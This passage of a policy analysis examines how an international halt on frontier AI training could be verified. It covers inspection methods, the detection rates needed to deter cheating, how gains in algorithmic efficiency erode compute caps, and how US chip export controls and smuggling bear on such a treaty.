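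Baker and colleagues believe that several such methods could each provide meaningful evidence that a country was complying. But they think a determined government could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have developed them much further. Their paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its favorable assessment does not cover a cluster of 16 chips.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose a cruder solution for cases where the available checks cannot give enough assurance. The owner would switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off. This would be very reliable, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

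Inspection helps spies, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. The developer would first give the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits it to particular data and programs without revealing them. The centre would later check the files against the code, test whether they complied with the rules and report only the result.

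Who made the equipment would also matter. Nobody can fully inspect the structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so neither government could easily rule out a hidden function in the other's chips. Network devices and meters can use older, simpler chips that the two countries could make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might produce such devices in as little as several months, compared with years for new features inside AI chips.

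*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that even if a test reports only pass or fail, a long series of results could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Fearing this, each government would limit access, which would make its rival more doubtful and more inclined to demand access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

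### Why research is harder to observe

Research on better training methods can require very few chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from experiments that trained each model on a single machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation for their experiments, though some needed many chips for a short time.

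Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers. Developers also run many experiments that fail, and they have to test a new method on large models before relying on it. But researchers short of chips would waste less compute, so the results do not show how much each innovation needed.

Inspectors could watch researchers instead of chips. Scher estimated in 2025 that the top AI companies had only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff. He suggests interviewing them and placing auditors inside companies, much as every American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors. But researchers can think of new methods anywhere, and inspectors would have to distinguish banned methods for training general-purpose models from permitted ones for medical images.

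If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have few people to interview. They would then have to check what users were asking existing models to do, which would mean monitoring all the ordinary computing that a halt would still allow.

### How likely detection must be

Suppose that two countries have agreed to halt and that neither expects a catastrophe. In the earlier two-state table, keeping the halt is worth 0 to each of them. Secret work is worth 10 if nobody finds it. If the other side does find it, both return to racing and get −2. With a probability of detection d, a cheat can therefore expect

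10(1 − d) − 2d = 10 − 12d.

Cheating is worse than complying only if d is above 10/12, or about 83%. Other assumptions change the figure considerably:

| Change to the example | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Undetected work gains 30 instead of 10 | 94% |
| Sanctions make the result of being caught −10 | 50% |
| Members get a benefit worth 3, which a cheat loses if caught | 67% |
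| Detection comes so late that the cheat keeps a gain of 4 | No rate is high enough |

The last case is the most worrying for a halt, because a government can copy a finished model to other sites before inspectors arrive. Daley writes that finding a forbidden run only after the model is finished "provides information, not a warning". An inspectorate with a moderate chance of finding a project in its first month may deter more cheating than one that is certain to find it, but only after two years.

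No single method has to have an 83% chance of finding a secret project, because three independent methods with a 45% chance each would together have about that chance (1 − 0.55³). But the methods may not fail independently, since a government that put its chips in a military tunnel and chose only loyal staff would defeat several of them at once.

Nobody knows the actual detection rates. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, far below the required 83%, but smugglers do not face treaty inspectors. A rate of 83% seems achievable within a few years for a project with 100,000 chips if the inspected country cooperates, but very unlikely for one with 1,000 chips. The required rate falls to zero for a government that believes in the earlier example's 15% risk of catastrophe, because it would lose by continuing alone even if nobody found out.

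### How a compute cap weakens

If training methods become r times as efficient every year, a tenfold improvement takes log 10 / log r years. After that, a run at the cap can produce a model that used to need ten times as much compute.

The most common estimate of r, which MIRI also uses, is about 3. It comes from a study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly gives a range of 2 to 6.

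*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a newer estimate, a factor of about 6 a year. It also includes a rougher check based on models that matched earlier ones with less compute. That check gave factors from 2 to 400 a year, and the paper describes the method as unreliable.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It finds that the compute developers need to match an ability others already have fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes the later stages of training. One commenter on the LessWrong version accepted 16 to 26 as a rough measure of falling costs but thought it overstated the improvement in methods.

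| Efficiency gain each year | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

A tenfold gain would also make cheating easier to hide. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would then need only 10,000, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. After two years, MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to about 10<sup>23</sup> at the slowest of these rates and 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the fastest. The draft now allows runs of 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations without permission.

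All these rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data. If so, a ban on algorithm research would not affect most of the progress unless it also covered data preparation.

Supporters of a halt can reply that these rates come from years in which companies kept buying more chips, and that a halt would slow the gains. Some evidence supports this. University of Chicago researchers found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test, as one of them explains in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Methods are commonly thought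 to have become 22,000 times as efficient over a decade, but for very small models the gain could be only about 20 times. If new methods help mainly in bigger models, capping model size should slow progress.

But the models in that comparison used about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a hundred-millionth of MIRI's cap, so the cap would still allow models large enough to benefit from many improvements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that some gains would continue even if the world's supply of compute stopped growing.

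Barnett offers more hope for later years. The compute behind a typical innovation has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and by 2028 the median innovation could require hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap might then block much more research than it would have in the past. If a halt reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a tenfold improvement would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. Governments would still have to lower the cap, but they would have time to negotiate each reduction.

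### How chip controls could help a halt

American chip controls already require companies to collect some of the information needed to verify a halt. Under the rule of November 2026, chip sellers must find out who uses the foreign data centres they supply, and some must report their shipments to BIS every month. Investigators have also learned a good deal about smuggling routes and front companies. An inspectorate could start with these records, although Washington would have to share them and China would want to check them.

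The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require that, within 180 days of its becoming law, exported AI chips have a way to verify their location, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would have to tell BIS if anyone disabled the location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports, but it was still not law in early December.

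Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). A treaty could offer similar rewards for reporting secret data centres.

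The controls also give the United States something to trade, because it could offer access to chips to members that comply. In the detection example, a benefit worth 3 to those members reduces the required detection rate from 83% to 67%. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might not have to ban their sale to whole countries, which would give China more chips and American companies more customers.

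China can bargain in the same way. In early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a ban on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres, along with other restrictions on Chinese technology. According to Lawfare, it wanted to avoid antagonising Beijing after their dispute over rare earths. This shows that the two governments trade concessions on technology, but not that either would trade them for a halt.

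### How chip controls could get in its way

China has already objected to location tracking. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to put tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or any way for outsiders to switch them off.

Beijing's suspicion suits its aim of getting Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, but it also has some basis. A feature that lets Washington locate China's chips could help the American armed forces choose targets, and a buyer cannot easily check what else the chip does. Washington would be just as suspicious of a tracker designed by Huawei. To verify a halt, the two countries would probably do better with jointly built devices outside the chip, so the technology Congress wants may be of limited use.

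Chip controls can also damage negotiations. Daley notes that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of disputes over export controls. Chinese state media might have described Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown as containment anyway, but he gave them good evidence by combining the proposal with tighter limits on China's chips.

The controls have also led buyers to smuggle chips and hide them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, enough for 66 secret sites of 10,000 each. The owners have good reason not to declare these chips to inspectors, who might pass the information to American prosecutors. A halt would therefore probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips, which Congress would dislike.

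The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, in factories that American officials cannot enter. The United States can count H200s made in Taiwan much more easily than Huawei chips made in Shanghai. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and the controls on chipmaking equipment have kept its output small. Without the equipment controls, there might soon be many more Chinese chips to register and factories to inspect.

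Controls on equipment therefore seem more useful to a future halt than controls on finished chips. Chip controls create a stock of smuggled chips and deny China a benefit that might persuade it to accept inspectors. Washington could offer licenses for chips that stay in jointly inspected data centres. But older chips may not be enough, since Beijing has left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing would probably want Nvidia's newest chips or the right to rent them abroad, and Washington has made both harder to get in the last months of 2026.
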